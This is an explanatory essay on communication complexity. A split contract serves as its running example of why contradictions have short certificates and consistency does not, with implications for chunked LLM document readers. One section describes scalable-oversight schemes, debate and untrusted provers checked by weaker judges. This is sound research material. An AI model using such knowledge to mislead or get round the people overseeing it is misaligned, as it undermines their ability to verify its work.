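# Certifying a flaw in a long document versus certifying that it has none

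## Checking a document too long for one reader

Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much information several parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds only part of the data. The nondeterministic version of the theory studies how long a message must be to prove to all the parties that a claim about the whole is true. For a long document shared among several readers, the theory makes precise an imbalance that most editors and lawyers will recognise: two passages can be enough to prove that the document contradicts itself, but there is no comparably short proof that it never does.

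Contradictions build up in rule books because different people revise different parts in different years. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a contradiction-finding program on the personnel rules of the University of South Florida and the US Department of Defense, and confirmed five previously unknown conflicts. The university's Regulation 10.206 lets it dismiss an employee without permanent status "at any time without the right to grieve such action", but Regulation 10.213 allows the same employees to file a grievance if the university applies a regulation wrongly. In the Defense Department's manual, one volume gives people on a reemployment list priority over military spouses, while another requires the hiring office to select a spouse who is among the best-qualified candidates. Each of these rules makes sense on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the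 conflicts.

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological studies from the early 1990s in which readers struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the two passages were far apart.

A second difficulty with long documents is that one reader may not read the whole text. A law firm divides a long contract among several associates, and engineers do much the same with language models. A "chunk" here is a piece of a long document that one reader reads without seeing the rest. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why engineers use chunks. In its tests, on models from 2024 such as GPT-4o, accuracy fell as the input grew, and past some length it fell fast enough that weak models reading chunks often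 beat a strong model reading everything. But when the answer depends on several chunks together, a reader who sees only one of them cannot supply it, however good that reader is.

Dividing a document between readers can hide a contradiction. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists the possible results of splitting an inconsistent set of claims in two: the first part is inconsistent, the second part is, or both parts are consistent but conflict with each other. In the last case, two careful readers can each truthfully report finding nothing wrong, and anyone who combines their reports will wrongly conclude that the whole set is consistent.

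### A contract of 2,000 clauses

A simplified example is a contract with 2,000 clauses, 1,000 in each half. Each clause is about one of a million numbered possible facts, such as "the supplier pays for insurance" or "the buyer may inspect the warehouse". Every clause in the first half asserts one of these facts, and every clause in the second half denies one. A contradiction is a fact that the contract both asserts and denies, as when clause 212 asserts fact 48,310 and clause 1,745 denies it.

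Two readers each check one half of the document as a chunk. One half contains only assertions and the other only denials. Because the facts are independent, neither half can contradict itself, so both readers find no flaw, even if the two halves contradict each other.

The number of places to look for a contradiction is the number of pairs of clauses. With m clauses, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, because each clause can pair with m − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. For 2,000 clauses that is 1,999,000 pairs. Only the 1,000,000 pairs that join a clause in the first half to one in the second can be contradictory; the other 999,000 lie within one half. Doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the count, so 4,000 clauses make 7,998,000 pairs. A person who spent ten seconds on each pair in the 2,000-clause contract would need about 5,550 hours, or nearly three working years.

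If both halves of this contract were on one desk, a clerk wouldn't compare every pair of clauses but would sort them by fact number and look for a number that appears in both halves. Real clauses have no such numbers. Two of them can conflict over who has the final say on a request without using any opposing words, and it takes some thought to see that they are about the same thing. It is just as easy to see a contradiction where there is none. Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both, so a strict leave rule for temporary staff does not contradict a generous one for professors. One collection on which they tested their program, the personnel policies of a local government body, had 1,755 clauses and therefore 1,539,135 pairs. A collection of that size may well fit into a single prompt, but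 they point out that a language model given the full text still has no mechanism for working through the comparisons one by one.

The simplified contract leaves out scope, exceptions, and conflicts that appear only when three or more clauses are read together. It keeps the feature that matters here, a defect that arises from two chunks together and is in neither alone.

### Two kinds of claim

"This contract contradicts itself" is an existential claim, which is true if there is at least one fact that the contract both asserts and denies. "This contract is consistent" is a universal claim, which is true only if no pair of statements in the contract is contradictory.

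Someone can show that the contract contains a contradiction by pointing to two clauses, such as 212 and 1,745. Anyone who doubts it can read those two clauses, and it doesn't matter how the person found them, whether that person is honest, or whether they have read anything else in the contract. No single pair of clauses can show that the contract is free of contradictions. If a defender of the contract shows that clauses 3 and 1,400 are compatible, any of the remaining 1,998,999 pairs could still conflict.

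The task Tan and colleagues set for language models has the same imbalance. The model must say whether a document is inconsistent, and if it answers "yes" it must also produce the offending sentences. Tan and colleagues argue that a bare "yes" is unhelpful even when it is right, because the user cannot verify it. A "no" comes with no evidence in their task, and it is hard to see what that evidence would be.

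Still, some universal claims have very short proofs. Suppose that every fact in the first half of the contract has a number up to 500,000 and every fact in the second half has a higher one, perhaps because the first half is all about payment and the second all about delivery. Then one sentence saying so would establish that the contract is consistent, and each reader could confirm their part of it without looking at the other half. Few contracts are divided so neatly, but the others might have some other short proof, perhaps one that no lawyer would think of. We need an exact measure of "short" to determine whether every consistent contract has a short proof of some kind, technically called a certificate.

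### Alice, Bob and the bits between them

The unit of measure is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty bits can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to name any one of a million facts. The base-2 logarithm reverses this calculation, so naming one of n things takes log₂ n bits, rounded up to a whole number.

Computer scientists traditionally call the two readers Alice and Bob. Alice has the first half of the contract and Bob has the second. Andrew Yao introduced this model in 1979, and Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives its rules. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a protocol, which fixes who speaks when and what they send. They cooperate fully, and the only constraint is that each message can depend only on the sender's half and the earlier messages. Each protocol is measured by the largest number of bits it uses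 for any contract. The communication complexity of a question is the smallest such number among protocols that always answer it correctly.

In the obvious protocol for the contract, Alice sends Bob the numbers of all 1,000 of her facts, at 20 bits each, and Bob compares them with his own and sends back a one-bit verdict, for a total of 20,001 bits. The order of her facts doesn't matter, so she and Bob can instead number all the possible sets of 1,000 facts in advance. Alice then sends only the number of her set, which takes about 11,400 bits. Rao and Yehudayoff's *Communication Complexity* treats this case, in which two people each hold a small set of items from a large stock and want to know whether they have any in common. The general problem, with sets of any size, is called set disjointness, and *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes it as central to the field.

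Alice and Bob need to exchange more than their conclusions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one AI agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Asked for the chance that the right connector arrived, each agent correctly says 50%, and would say so whichever type it had seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but exchanging the connector types would settle the question. Similarly, Alice's report that her half contains no contradiction doesn't help Bob, because he already knew that.

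The amount of communication needed depends heavily on the question. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, analyse a long input split equally among several AI agents. If every agent knows which entry to look up, the one that has it reports it, and the amount of communication stays the same however long the input is. If the answer lies at the end of a chain of facts (such as the friend of someone's boss), communication grows with the number of links.

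The amount of communication needed also depends on whether anyone knows where to look. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has a table of yes-or-no entries and a second agent knows which entry is wanted. For a table of 1,024 entries, the second agent can name the entry in 10 bits and get its answer in one more. If the agent with the table has to speak first, and only once, it must send a number of bits proportional to the size of the whole table. Naming the entry saves nearly all of the communication, but only because the second agent knows at the outset which entry to name, and neither Alice nor Bob knows where to look.

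Communication complexity counts the bits Alice and Bob exchange, not the time they spend thinking. A lower bound on the number of bits therefore applies to any two readers who have only their own halves and their messages, including AI models, however capable they are. But the number of bits can understate the work, because it doesn't include the work of using the information once it has been delivered. When Chu and Shen gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 a complete table of 1,024 entries, it looked up the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times the allowance for reasoning, it got all 25 right.

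### Reading only what somebody points to

Supervising AI systems runs into the same difficulty, because human reading time is scarce. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a company that trains a language model to draft long legal contracts. To tell the model whether a draft was good, somebody has to verify every passage, and having a person read a whole contract carefully for a single training signal would be absurdly expensive. Two families of proposals try to let the person read only what somebody points to. In the first, a strong but untrusted prover has to convince a weaker verifier, who checks the proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the verifier as interrogating the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim. The second is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, and in which two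 AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, usually a human. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe the hope that each side can zoom in on particular flaws in the other's argument until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, also measure the judge's work in bits, by counting how many the judge has to inspect. In a debate over the 2,000-clause contract, one system would say that the contract is consistent, the other would answer that clauses 212 and 1,745 conflict, and the judge would read only those two clauses.

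## What a certificate is, and why a contradiction has a short one

The nondeterministic version of the theory adds a third party, the prover, to Alice and Bob. The prover has read the whole contract and tries to convince them both of some claim about it, such as that the contract contradicts itself. It sends them both the same message, and they may then exchange a few bits with each other before accepting or rejecting the claim. Brown (2012), in *Nondeterminism*, calls the prover all-powerful, meaning that it can complete any search or calculation. But Alice and Bob have no reason to trust it, and it may send them anything, including a message meant to mislead them.

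The prover, Alice and Bob agree in advance on what each message means. *On the Combinatorial Lower Bound for the Extension Complexity* (2017) describes a protocol of this kind as a list of possible messages together with a rule for how Alice and Bob react to each. The prover can only choose a message from the list.

The rule must satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true, at least one message makes Alice and Bob accept it. Soundness means that if the claim is false, they reject it whatever message they get. A message they accept under a rule with both properties is a certificate. Brown points out that either condition is trivial to meet without the other. Alice and Bob could achieve completeness by accepting every claim without opening the contract, and soundness by rejecting every claim.

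If Alice and Bob accept, the claim is true, but if they reject, they learn only that this message failed to prove it. Soundness means that no message can make them accept a false claim, while completeness means only that at least one message will make them accept a true one. A careless or malicious prover can therefore always get a true claim rejected.

The same conditions make sense for more than two readers. Chang, Lee and Tsai (2026), in *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity*, study networks in which each computer sees only its own label and those of its neighbours. A central prover assigns the labels to prove a claim about the whole network, for instance that it would stay connected if any one link failed. If the claim is true, some set of labels makes every computer accept, and if it is false, every set makes at least one reject. Twenty associates who share a long contract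 could work the same way, and one objection would be enough to reject the proof.

The nondeterministic communication complexity of a claim is the smallest worst-case number of bits that any complete and sound proof system needs, counting both the message and the bits Alice and Bob exchange to check it. Brown and *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank* (2026) both use this definition. Roughgarden counts only the message, because the prover could include in it everything Alice and Bob would have said, leaving them only to confirm their own parts. Under either convention, "this contract contradicts itself" and "this contract is consistent" are separate claims, and each has its own complexity.

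### Twenty-two bits for a contradiction

Checking the simplified contract is an instance of set disjointness, with the facts that Alice's half asserts as one set and the facts that Bob's half denies as the other. Write n for the number of possible facts, which is a million here. In the general problem, either set may also be empty. (Anyone who looks up the literature should know that it is split on which answer counts as "yes". Brown's function equals 1 when the sets are disjoint, while the one that Chattopadhyay and Pitassi (2010), in *The Story of Set Disjointness*, define equals 1 when they overlap.)

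The flaw certificate is the number of a fact that the contract both asserts and denies. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The prover sends Alice and Bob a fact number i, such as 48,310.
2. Alice looks through her half and tells Bob, in one bit, whether it asserts fact i.
3. Bob looks through his half and tells Alice, in one bit, whether it denies fact i.
4. They accept if both answers are yes, and otherwise reject.

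This protocol is complete, because a contradictory contract asserts and denies at least one fact, and the prover can name it. It is also sound, because no fact in a consistent contract is both asserted and denied, so at least one reader answers no whichever of the million numbers the prover sends. The message takes log₂ n bits, rounded up, and the check takes two more. For a million facts, the total is 20 + 2 = 22 bits.

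Without the prover, Alice needed about 11,400 bits to send Bob her whole set. The size of the flaw certificate doesn't depend on the contract's length, so the certificate would still be 22 bits for a contract with 200,000 clauses about the same million facts. Doubling the number of possible facts would add one bit.

Naming the fact works better than naming the two clauses, 212 and 1,745, because each reader can check the fact against their own half alone. Each half has 1,000 clauses, so two clause numbers also take 20 bits. But Alice can't see clause 1,745 and Bob can't see clause 212, so they would still have to find out whether the two clauses are about the same fact. The obvious way is for Alice to read out her fact number, which takes another 20 bits.

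The method also works for things other than contradictions. In Roughgarden's example, a prover wants to show that Alice's and Bob's bit strings differ, as when two people hold what should be identical copies of a file. The prover names one position where the copies differ and says which copy has the 1 there. For million-bit files, this takes 21 bits, and each person only has to check that position in their own copy.

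### Rectangles and covers

To find out whether a claim has short certificates, we can ask which contracts can share one. Suppose two contracts each assert and deny fact 48,310. If we swap their second halves, the two new contracts also assert and deny it, so "48,310" is a certificate for them too. Roughgarden calls this property closure under "mix and match". It holds for every possible message, because Alice's answer depends only on her half and Bob's only on his. The contracts for which they both answer yes therefore form a rectangle, which is the set of all combinations of certain first halves with certain second halves.

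With only two possible facts, every contract fits in a small table. Alice's half can assert nothing, fact 1, fact 2 or both, and Bob's half can deny nothing, fact 1, fact 2 or both. Each cell below lists the certificates Alice and Bob would accept for that contract, and a dash marks a consistent contract.

| Alice's half asserts | Bob's denies nothing | Bob's denies fact 1 | Bob's denies fact 2 | Bob's denies both |
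|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | – | – |
| fact 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| fact 2 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| both | – | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |

Nine of the sixteen contracts are consistent and seven are contradictory. Certificate "1" works in the four cells where the rows "fact 1" and "both" meet the columns for fact 1 and both. These cells don't touch on the page, but they form a rectangle here because a rectangle is any choice of rows combined with any choice of columns. Certificate "2" also works in a rectangle of four cells. The two rectangles share the bottom right cell, so together they contain 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 cells, which are exactly the contradictory contracts. A collection of rectangles that together contain every contradictory contract and no consistent one is a cover of the contradictory contracts.

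One rectangle would not be enough. It would have to contain the contract that asserts and denies only fact 1 and the contract that asserts and denies only fact 2. It would then also contain the contract that combines the first one's assertion with the second one's denial, which is consistent. The same argument works for any two of n facts, so the smallest cover has exactly n rectangles.

The size of the smallest cover, t, determines the length of the shortest certificate. Brown proves this in two steps, which apply to any yes-or-no question about divided data.

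Suppose first that there is a cover with t rectangles. Alice and Bob number the rectangles in advance. The prover sends the number of a rectangle that contains the contract, Alice says whether her half is among that rectangle's first halves, and Bob says whether his is among its second halves. The protocol is complete because the cover includes every contradictory contract, and sound because it includes no consistent one. The rectangle's number takes log₂ t bits, rounded up, and the two answers take one bit each.

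Suppose that in a complete and sound proof system, the prover, Alice and Bob send c bits in all. There are then at most 2ᶜ possible records of what they send during a proof. The contracts that can produce a given record form a rectangle, because each bit Alice sends depends only on her half and on what came before, and likewise for Bob. By completeness, every contradictory contract can produce a record that ends in acceptance, and by soundness no consistent contract can. The accepting records therefore give a cover with at most 2ᶜ rectangles. Since every cover needs at least t rectangles, c is at least log₂ t.

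Wunderlich (2026), in *A note on exact external information complexity*, states that a flaw certificate needs at least log₂ t bits, rounded up, and at most two more. For a million facts that is between 20 and 22 bits, so no cleverer scheme could save more than two bits. This remains true if each half must have exactly 1,000 clauses. Each half can be given 999 facts that never conflict, and any of the remaining 998,002 facts can still be the only contradiction, so the certificate needs at least 20 bits.

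These certificates can be short only because the rectangles may overlap. A contract with 30 contradictions has 30 valid certificates, and the prover may send any of them. If each contradictory contract had to have exactly one valid certificate, the rectangles could not overlap. The table above would then need three rectangles instead of two, and a standard argument from linear algebra shows that a table for n facts would need at least 2ⁿ − 1. For the contract with 1,000 clauses in each half, the certificate would grow from 20 bits to about 11,400, no shorter than a message containing Alice's entire set. For example, a prover who always had to name the lowest-numbered contradiction would also have to show that no lower-numbered fact is contradictory, which is a universal claim.

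Covers also give a reason to study such an artificial contract. Whenever a claim about divided data has a list of t certificates, each of which Alice and Bob check separately against their own parts, Alice can write down the numbers of the certificates she accepts, and Bob can do the same. The claim is true exactly when some number is on both lists. If we treat Alice's list as the asserted facts and Bob's as the denied ones, the claim becomes "this contract contradicts itself", for a contract with t possible facts. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi call set disjointness complete in this sense among two-party problems with short certificates.

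### Existing, finding and checking

A claim may have a short certificate that nobody has found, because completeness guarantees only that a certificate exists. Quoting the University of South Florida's two grievance regulations side by side proves that they conflict, but nobody noticed the conflict until a program found it.

The theory doesn't count the work of finding the certificate. It starts counting the 22 bits when the prover sends the number. This omission is easier to see in a second definition of nondeterministic communication, used by Chattopadhyay and Pitassi, which replaces the prover with random choices by Alice and Bob. They must never declare a consistent contract contradictory, and they must have some chance, however small, of noticing each contradictory one. For example, Alice might pick one of her 1,000 facts at random and send its number to Bob, who replies whether his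 half denies it. This takes 21 bits. If the contract has a single contradiction, she picks the right fact one time in a thousand, which satisfies the definition but is hopeless for reviewing contracts. On average she would need a thousand attempts and 21,000 bits, more than it would take to send Bob all her facts.

Finding a certificate can take a lot of communication even when everyone knows that one exists. Gavinsky (2016), in *Communication complexity of inevitable intersection*, constructs two collections of sets such that every set in the first shares an element with every set in the second. Alice gets a set from one collection and Bob gets one from the other, so they know from the start that their sets overlap. A prover could name a common element in log₂ n bits. To find one themselves, Alice and Bob need a number of bits proportional to what it would take Alice to identify her whole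 set, even if they may use randomness and sometimes err.

Checking takes only two bits, but Alice may have to look through all 1,000 of her clauses before she can send hers. If the prover added the two clause numbers, the total would rise from 22 bits to 42, but Alice and Bob would each have only one clause to read, so the longer certificate is better for human readers. The two-bit check also requires each reader to be able to tell, without seeing the other half, whether a clause asserts or denies the fact in question. The numbering guarantees this in the simplified contract, but an ordinary contract may need a lawyer to interpret it.

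## Why consistency has no short certificate

A prover can show that the simplified contract is consistent by sending Alice and Bob a set S of facts. Alice checks that every fact her half asserts is in S, Bob checks that every fact his half denies is outside S, and they accept if both checks succeed. The scheme is sound because no fact can be both inside S and outside it. It is complete because, for a consistent contract, the prover can choose S to be exactly the facts that Alice's half asserts. However, the message needs one bit per possible fact to indicate whether that fact is in S, so it takes a million bits for a million facts, whereas 20 bits are enough to identify a contradictory fact.

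Each of those bits rules out one possible flaw certificate. If someone claims that fact 48,310 is a contradiction, bit 48,310 shows which reader can reject the claim. Bob can if the fact is in S, since his half doesn't deny it, and Alice can if it isn't. Hoyrup (2026), in *A note on the nondeterministic communication complexity of equality*, proves that this works for any yes-or-no question about divided data, so if t certificates are enough to prove one answer, a t-bit message is enough to prove the other. A consistency certificate therefore never has to be more than exponentially longer than a flaw certificate, and the simplified contract reaches that limit.

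### A fooling set of 2ⁿ contracts

To rule out every cleverer scheme, it is enough to find many consistent contracts, no two of which can share a certificate. Such a list is a fooling set, a tool that Dolev and Feder (1992), in *Determinism vs. Nondeterminism in Multiparty Communication Complexity*, trace back to Yao. Bun (2019), in *Fooling Sets, Rank, and Covers*, and Chattopadhyay and Pitassi both use the following one for set disjointness:

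1. For each set S of facts, write a contract whose first half asserts exactly the facts in S and whose second half denies all the others. Each of the n facts is either in S or not, so there are 2ⁿ of these contracts, and all of them are consistent.
2. Take any two of them, built from different sets S and T. Some fact i is in one set but not in the other. Suppose that it is in S.
3. If the two contracts shared a certificate, Alice and Bob would also accept it for the contract that combines the first half built from S with the second half built from T, because the contracts that a certificate works for form a rectangle.
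4. But that first half asserts i, and that second half denies everything outside T, including i. Alice and Bob would be accepting a contradictory contract, which soundness forbids.

If i is in T instead, swapping the halves the other way gives the contradiction. So any complete and sound scheme needs at least 2ⁿ certificates, and therefore at least n bits. Sending the division S takes n bits plus two for the check, so no other scheme can save more than two bits.

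These contracts are hard to certify because each one settles every fact. The first half of a contract is therefore compatible only with its own second half, or with a second half that denies fewer of the same facts.

### The case of two facts

Two possible facts give four divisions: A (S is empty), B (S contains only fact 1), C (S contains only fact 2) and D (S contains both). Each cell of the table lists the divisions that work as certificates for that contract, and a cross marks a contradictory contract.

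| Alice's half asserts | Bob's denies nothing | Bob's denies fact 1 | Bob's denies fact 2 | Bob's denies both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C, D | A, C | A, B | A |
| fact 1 | B, D | × | B | × |
| fact 2 | C, D | C | × | × |
| both | D | × | × | × |

The fooling set is the diagonal from the top right to the bottom left. Each contract on it has only one certificate, so we can name the contract after its letter. For example, contract B asserts fact 1 and denies fact 2. The four contracts make six pairs, and in every pair at least one exchange of halves produces a contradiction:

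| Pair | Exchange that produces a contradiction | Contradictory facts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | first half of B, second half of A | 1 |
| A and C | first half of C, second half of A | 2 |
| A and D | first half of D, second half of A | 1 and 2 |
| B and C | first half of B, second half of C | 1 |
| B and D | first half of D, second half of B | 2 |
| C and D | first half of D, second half of C | 1 |

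So the consistent contracts need at least four certificates, and four are enough, because each of the nine has at least one letter in the first table. The seven contradictory contracts need only two. A certificate therefore takes two bits for a consistent contract and one bit for a contradictory one. With 20 possible facts, the lengths are 20 bits and 5 bits, and with a million possible facts, they are a million bits and 20 bits.

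### Two thousand clauses and a million facts

The contracts in this fooling set would have a million clauses each, unlike any real contract. The running example has 1,000 clauses in each half and says nothing about the other 998,000 facts. Because those facts are left open, the certificate can be much shorter, but it still takes about one bit per clause.

For the lower bound, ignore all but 2,000 of the facts. Let Alice's half assert any 1,000 of these and let Bob's half deny the other 1,000. Two different contracts of this kind cannot share a certificate, for the same reason as before. The number of such contracts is the number of ways to choose 1,000 things out of 2,000, which is about 4¹⁰⁰⁰ divided by the square root of 1,000π. Its logarithm is

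log₂(4¹⁰⁰⁰) − ½ log₂(1,000π) ≈ 2,000 − 5.8 = 1,994.2.

A consistency certificate therefore needs more than 1,994 bits, which means at least 1,995 whole ones.

Brown proves that about 2,000 bits are also enough. The certificates are again divisions of the facts, but Alice, Bob and the prover agree in advance on a list of N divisions, so the prover only has to send a position on the list. They can make the list by tossing a coin for each fact to decide whether it goes into S, and repeating this N times. When each half has k clauses, a random division works for a given consistent contract if the coins for Alice's k facts all come up heads and the coins for Bob's k facts all come up tails, which has probability 1/4ᵏ. The chance that all N divisions fail for that contract is (1 − 1/4ᵏ)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−N/4ᵏ).

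There are fewer than n²ᵏ consistent contracts, so the chance that the list fails for even one of them is less than n²ᵏ · e^(−N/4ᵏ). Once N is larger than 4ᵏ · 2k · ln n, this is below 1, and so at least one list of that length must work for every consistent contract. For k = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, the logarithm of that length is

2,000 + log₂(2,000 × 13.82) ≈ 2,000 + 14.75 = 2,014.75.

The message takes 2,015 bits and the check takes two more, for a total of 2,017, against 22 for a contradiction.

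Nobody could use this scheme, because its list would have more than 10⁶⁰⁶ entries and Brown's argument shows that a suitable list exists without constructing one. The scheme does show that the lower bound is nearly exact. A practical prover could send Alice's whole set in about 11,400 bits, but Alice can do that without a prover.

The 2,015 bits are only about 250 bytes, or a couple of sentences of text. The important difference is how the two kinds of certificate grow. If each half had 100,000 clauses instead of 1,000, a consistency certificate would need about 200,000 bits, while a flaw certificate would still need 22. Raising the number of possible facts from a million to a trillion would add only one bit to the consistency certificate.

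A consistency certificate also doesn't reduce how much Alice and Bob must read. Suppose Alice accepts a certificate without having read clause 212. Someone could rewrite that clause to assert a fact that Bob's half denies. Everything she had read would be the same, so she would accept the contradictory contract too. A sound scheme must therefore make Alice read all 1,000 of her clauses and Bob read all of his. With a flaw certificate that includes the clause numbers, each needs to read only one clause.

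### If both answers had short certificates

The imbalance between the two certificates is an instance of a general theorem. For a yes-or-no question f, write D(f) for the number of bits that Alice and Bob need to answer it without a prover, N(f) for the nondeterministic complexity of "yes", and N(¬f) for that of "no". Then

D(f) = O(N(f) · N(¬f)),

which means that D(f) is at most some constant times the product. If both answers had short certificates, the readers could find the right answer cheaply with no prover at all. Brown's lecture notes state the theorem without naming its discoverers. Dolev and Feder attribute it to a 1983 paper by Alfred Aho, Jeffrey Ullman and Mihalis Yannakakis on the flow of information in computer chips, and so do Babai, Frankl and Simon (1986), in *Complexity classes in communication complexity theory*, who call it surprising.

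Bun sketches a proof in which Alice and Bob narrow down the possible flaw certificates. At the start, every flaw certificate is live, meaning it might apply to their contract. No contract can have both a flaw certificate and a consistency certificate, so the rectangles of any such pair either share no first half or share no second half. In each round, Alice looks for a consistency certificate that accepts her half and whose rectangle shares a first half with at most half of the live flaw certificates. If she finds one, she sends Bob its number, and they cross off every flaw certificate that shares no first half with it, because those cannot accept her half. If she finds none, Bob tries the same with second halves.

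The contract is consistent if no live flaw certificates remain, and contradictory if both readers get stuck before then. If it were consistent, a certificate of its consistency would have no first half or no second half in common with each live flaw certificate, so at least one reader could use it to cross off half of them. If both kinds of certificate were 20 bits long, Alice and Bob could settle the question in at most 21 rounds of about 22 bits each, for a total of fewer than 500 bits.

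The theorem also shows, without a fooling set, that consistency has no short certificate. Hunter, Milojević and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions*, recall a linear-algebra proof that Alice and Bob need at least n bits to decide set disjointness on their own. A contradiction has a certificate of about log₂ n bits, so by the theorem a consistency certificate needs at least a constant times n / log₂ n bits. This bound is slightly weaker than the fooling-set bound, but the same reasoning applies to any question that takes the readers many bits to decide on their own and has a short certificate for one of its answers.

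Later work extended the theorem. According to Dolev and Feder, Bernd Halstenberg and Rüdiger Reischuk reduced the constant almost to 1 in 1988 and showed that the product is the best possible bound in general. Dolev and Feder proved a version for many readers who report to a coordinator, a setting closer to a law firm with twenty associates. There, too, if both answers have short certificates, the readers can manage without a prover with only a polynomial increase in communication. *On Communication Complexity of Classification Problems* (2017) has a counterpart for machine learning, where Alice and Bob each hold labelled examples and want to know whether any rule from an agreed class fits them all.

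The theorem allows both answers to take many bits to certify, and for some questions they do. Suppose Alice's half of a contract sets a budget, Bob's half states the total spending, and each amount is an n-bit number. Checking whether the spending exceeds the budget means computing the greater-than function, for which Brown gives lower bounds of n bits for one answer and n − 1 for the other. Without a prover, Alice and Bob need only n + 1 bits.

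A prover can demonstrate an overspend by sending a whole number that is at least as large as the budget and smaller than the spending, which takes n bits. Naming the first digit where the two amounts differ is not enough, because Alice and Bob would also have to check that all the earlier digits agree, which is a universal claim.

Fooling sets show that neither "within budget" nor "over budget" has a certificate much shorter than the amounts themselves. For "within budget", the fooling set contains all the contracts in which the spending equals the budget. Combining the smaller budget from any two of them with the larger spending gives an overspend. For "over budget", the set contains the contracts in which the spending is exactly one unit above the budget. Combining the larger budget from any two of them with the smaller spending gives a contract that stays within budget. For amounts up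 to a million, the bound is only about 20 bits, and anyone can read two numbers. But the example shows that a defect doesn't automatically have a certificate much shorter than the passages it involves.

### What chunk summaries have to contain

AI systems that read long documents in chunks usually pass summaries between the readers. *PARSER* (2026) describes a design in which a model reads the chunks in order and updates a written memory of key points after each one. In *HMARS* (2026), one agent per region condenses its text into a "memory card", and agents at a middle level merge groups of cards. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues list several other systems in which agents work in parallel and communicate very little before a manager combines their results.

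Suppose such a system always gives the right verdict on the simplified contract. Treat the agents that read the first half as Alice and those that read the second half as Bob, and record every message between them. If the verdict is "consistent", that record is a consistency certificate. A prover could send it to Alice and Bob, and each could check that they would have written the messages it attributes to them. If both confirm this, the system would have reached the verdict "consistent", which by assumption is correct. Gavinsky uses the same observation to derive a lower bound on communication from the difficulty of certifying disjointness. The summaries in the record must therefore total at least 1,995 bits for some contracts with 1,000 clauses in each half, and at least about 200,000 bits for some with 100,000.

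A system that reads the contract once from beginning to end needs even more. When it reaches the middle, its memory is all it has of the first half. Suppose two different first halves leave it with the same memory. One of them asserts a fact that the other doesn't, and some second half denies that fact but nothing else in either of them. The system would have to give the same verdict on both contracts, though only one is contradictory. So every possible first half must leave a different memory, which takes about 11,400 bits when each half has 1,000 clauses. The memory must be enough to reconstruct every fact the first half asserts, so a summary that loses any of them is not enough.

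*Set Disjointness*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, applies this reasoning to programs that process a long stream of numbers in one pass. It proves that such a program needs memory proportional to n even to estimate the number of times the most frequent number occurs to within a third. The most frequent fact number occurs once in a consistent contract and twice in a contradictory one.

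A useful summary of a 2,000-clause contract is still possible. Eleven thousand bits is about 1.4 kilobytes, which many systems have room for, although a model that writes ordinary prose would need far more space to record 1,000 facts. The difficulty comes when the document grows and the memory stays the same size. With 100,000 clauses in each half, a one-pass memory needs about 469,000 bits. Returning to the original text can help, and *HMARS* does this by selecting pages for each query before its strongest model answers. The agents can work out which pages to select from a question about the insurance clause, but not from the question of whether the document is consistent. Any pages that one agent sends to another also count towards the total.

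### Typical contracts and well-organised ones

The lower bounds so far are worst-case. They show that some consistent contracts need long certificates, but those contracts may be too peculiar for anyone to write in practice.

For the simplified contract, however, the typical case is about as bad as the worst. If Alice's 1,000 facts and Bob's 1,000 facts are chosen at random from the million, the two halves have one fact in common on average, and about 37% of such contracts are consistent. Each certificate divides the facts into those that Alice may assert and those that Bob may deny. The division that works for the most contracts is an even split, and even then the probability that Alice's 1,000 facts all fall on the correct side is below 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the same is true of Bob's. A certificate therefore works for fewer than one in 4¹⁰⁰⁰ contracts. A scheme that only had to work for half of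 the consistent contracts would still need 1,998 bits, and one that only had to work for one in a million of them would need 1,979.

*Set Disjointness* credits Babai, Frankl and Simon with a more general version of this argument, which also tolerates some errors. Their proof, like the example here, uses two random sets, each with a size equal to the square root of the number of possible elements.

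Randomness helps more when the halves can have any number of clauses. Hunter and colleagues explain that if the halves are statistically independent and the readers may be wrong about a small fraction of contracts, the number of bits they need is proportional to √n rather than n. Large independent halves almost always contradict each other somewhere, so Alice and Bob can answer "contradictory" without checking. But this helps little if someone wants to establish that a contract is consistent. A method that is sometimes wrong also doesn't produce certificates, and the two halves of a real contract are far from independent, since the same people wrote both about the same deal. Hunter and colleagues show that the number of bits needed can rise again as the halves become more closely related.

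Organisation can shorten the certificate. The payment-and-delivery contract needed only a one-sentence certificate because all of its asserted facts came before all of its denied ones. If the facts, sorted by number, fall into ten blocks that alternate between Alice and Bob, the prover can send the nine boundaries between the blocks at 20 bits each, or 180 bits in total. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis for Joins with Minesweeper* (2013), a paper on database queries, discusses certificates of this kind, which use gaps in sorted lists to prove that the lists have no element in common. The method stops shortening the certificate at around a hundred blocks. If assertions and denials alternated all the way through, the 1,999 boundaries would take almost 40,000 bits, more than three times as many as Alice's whole set.

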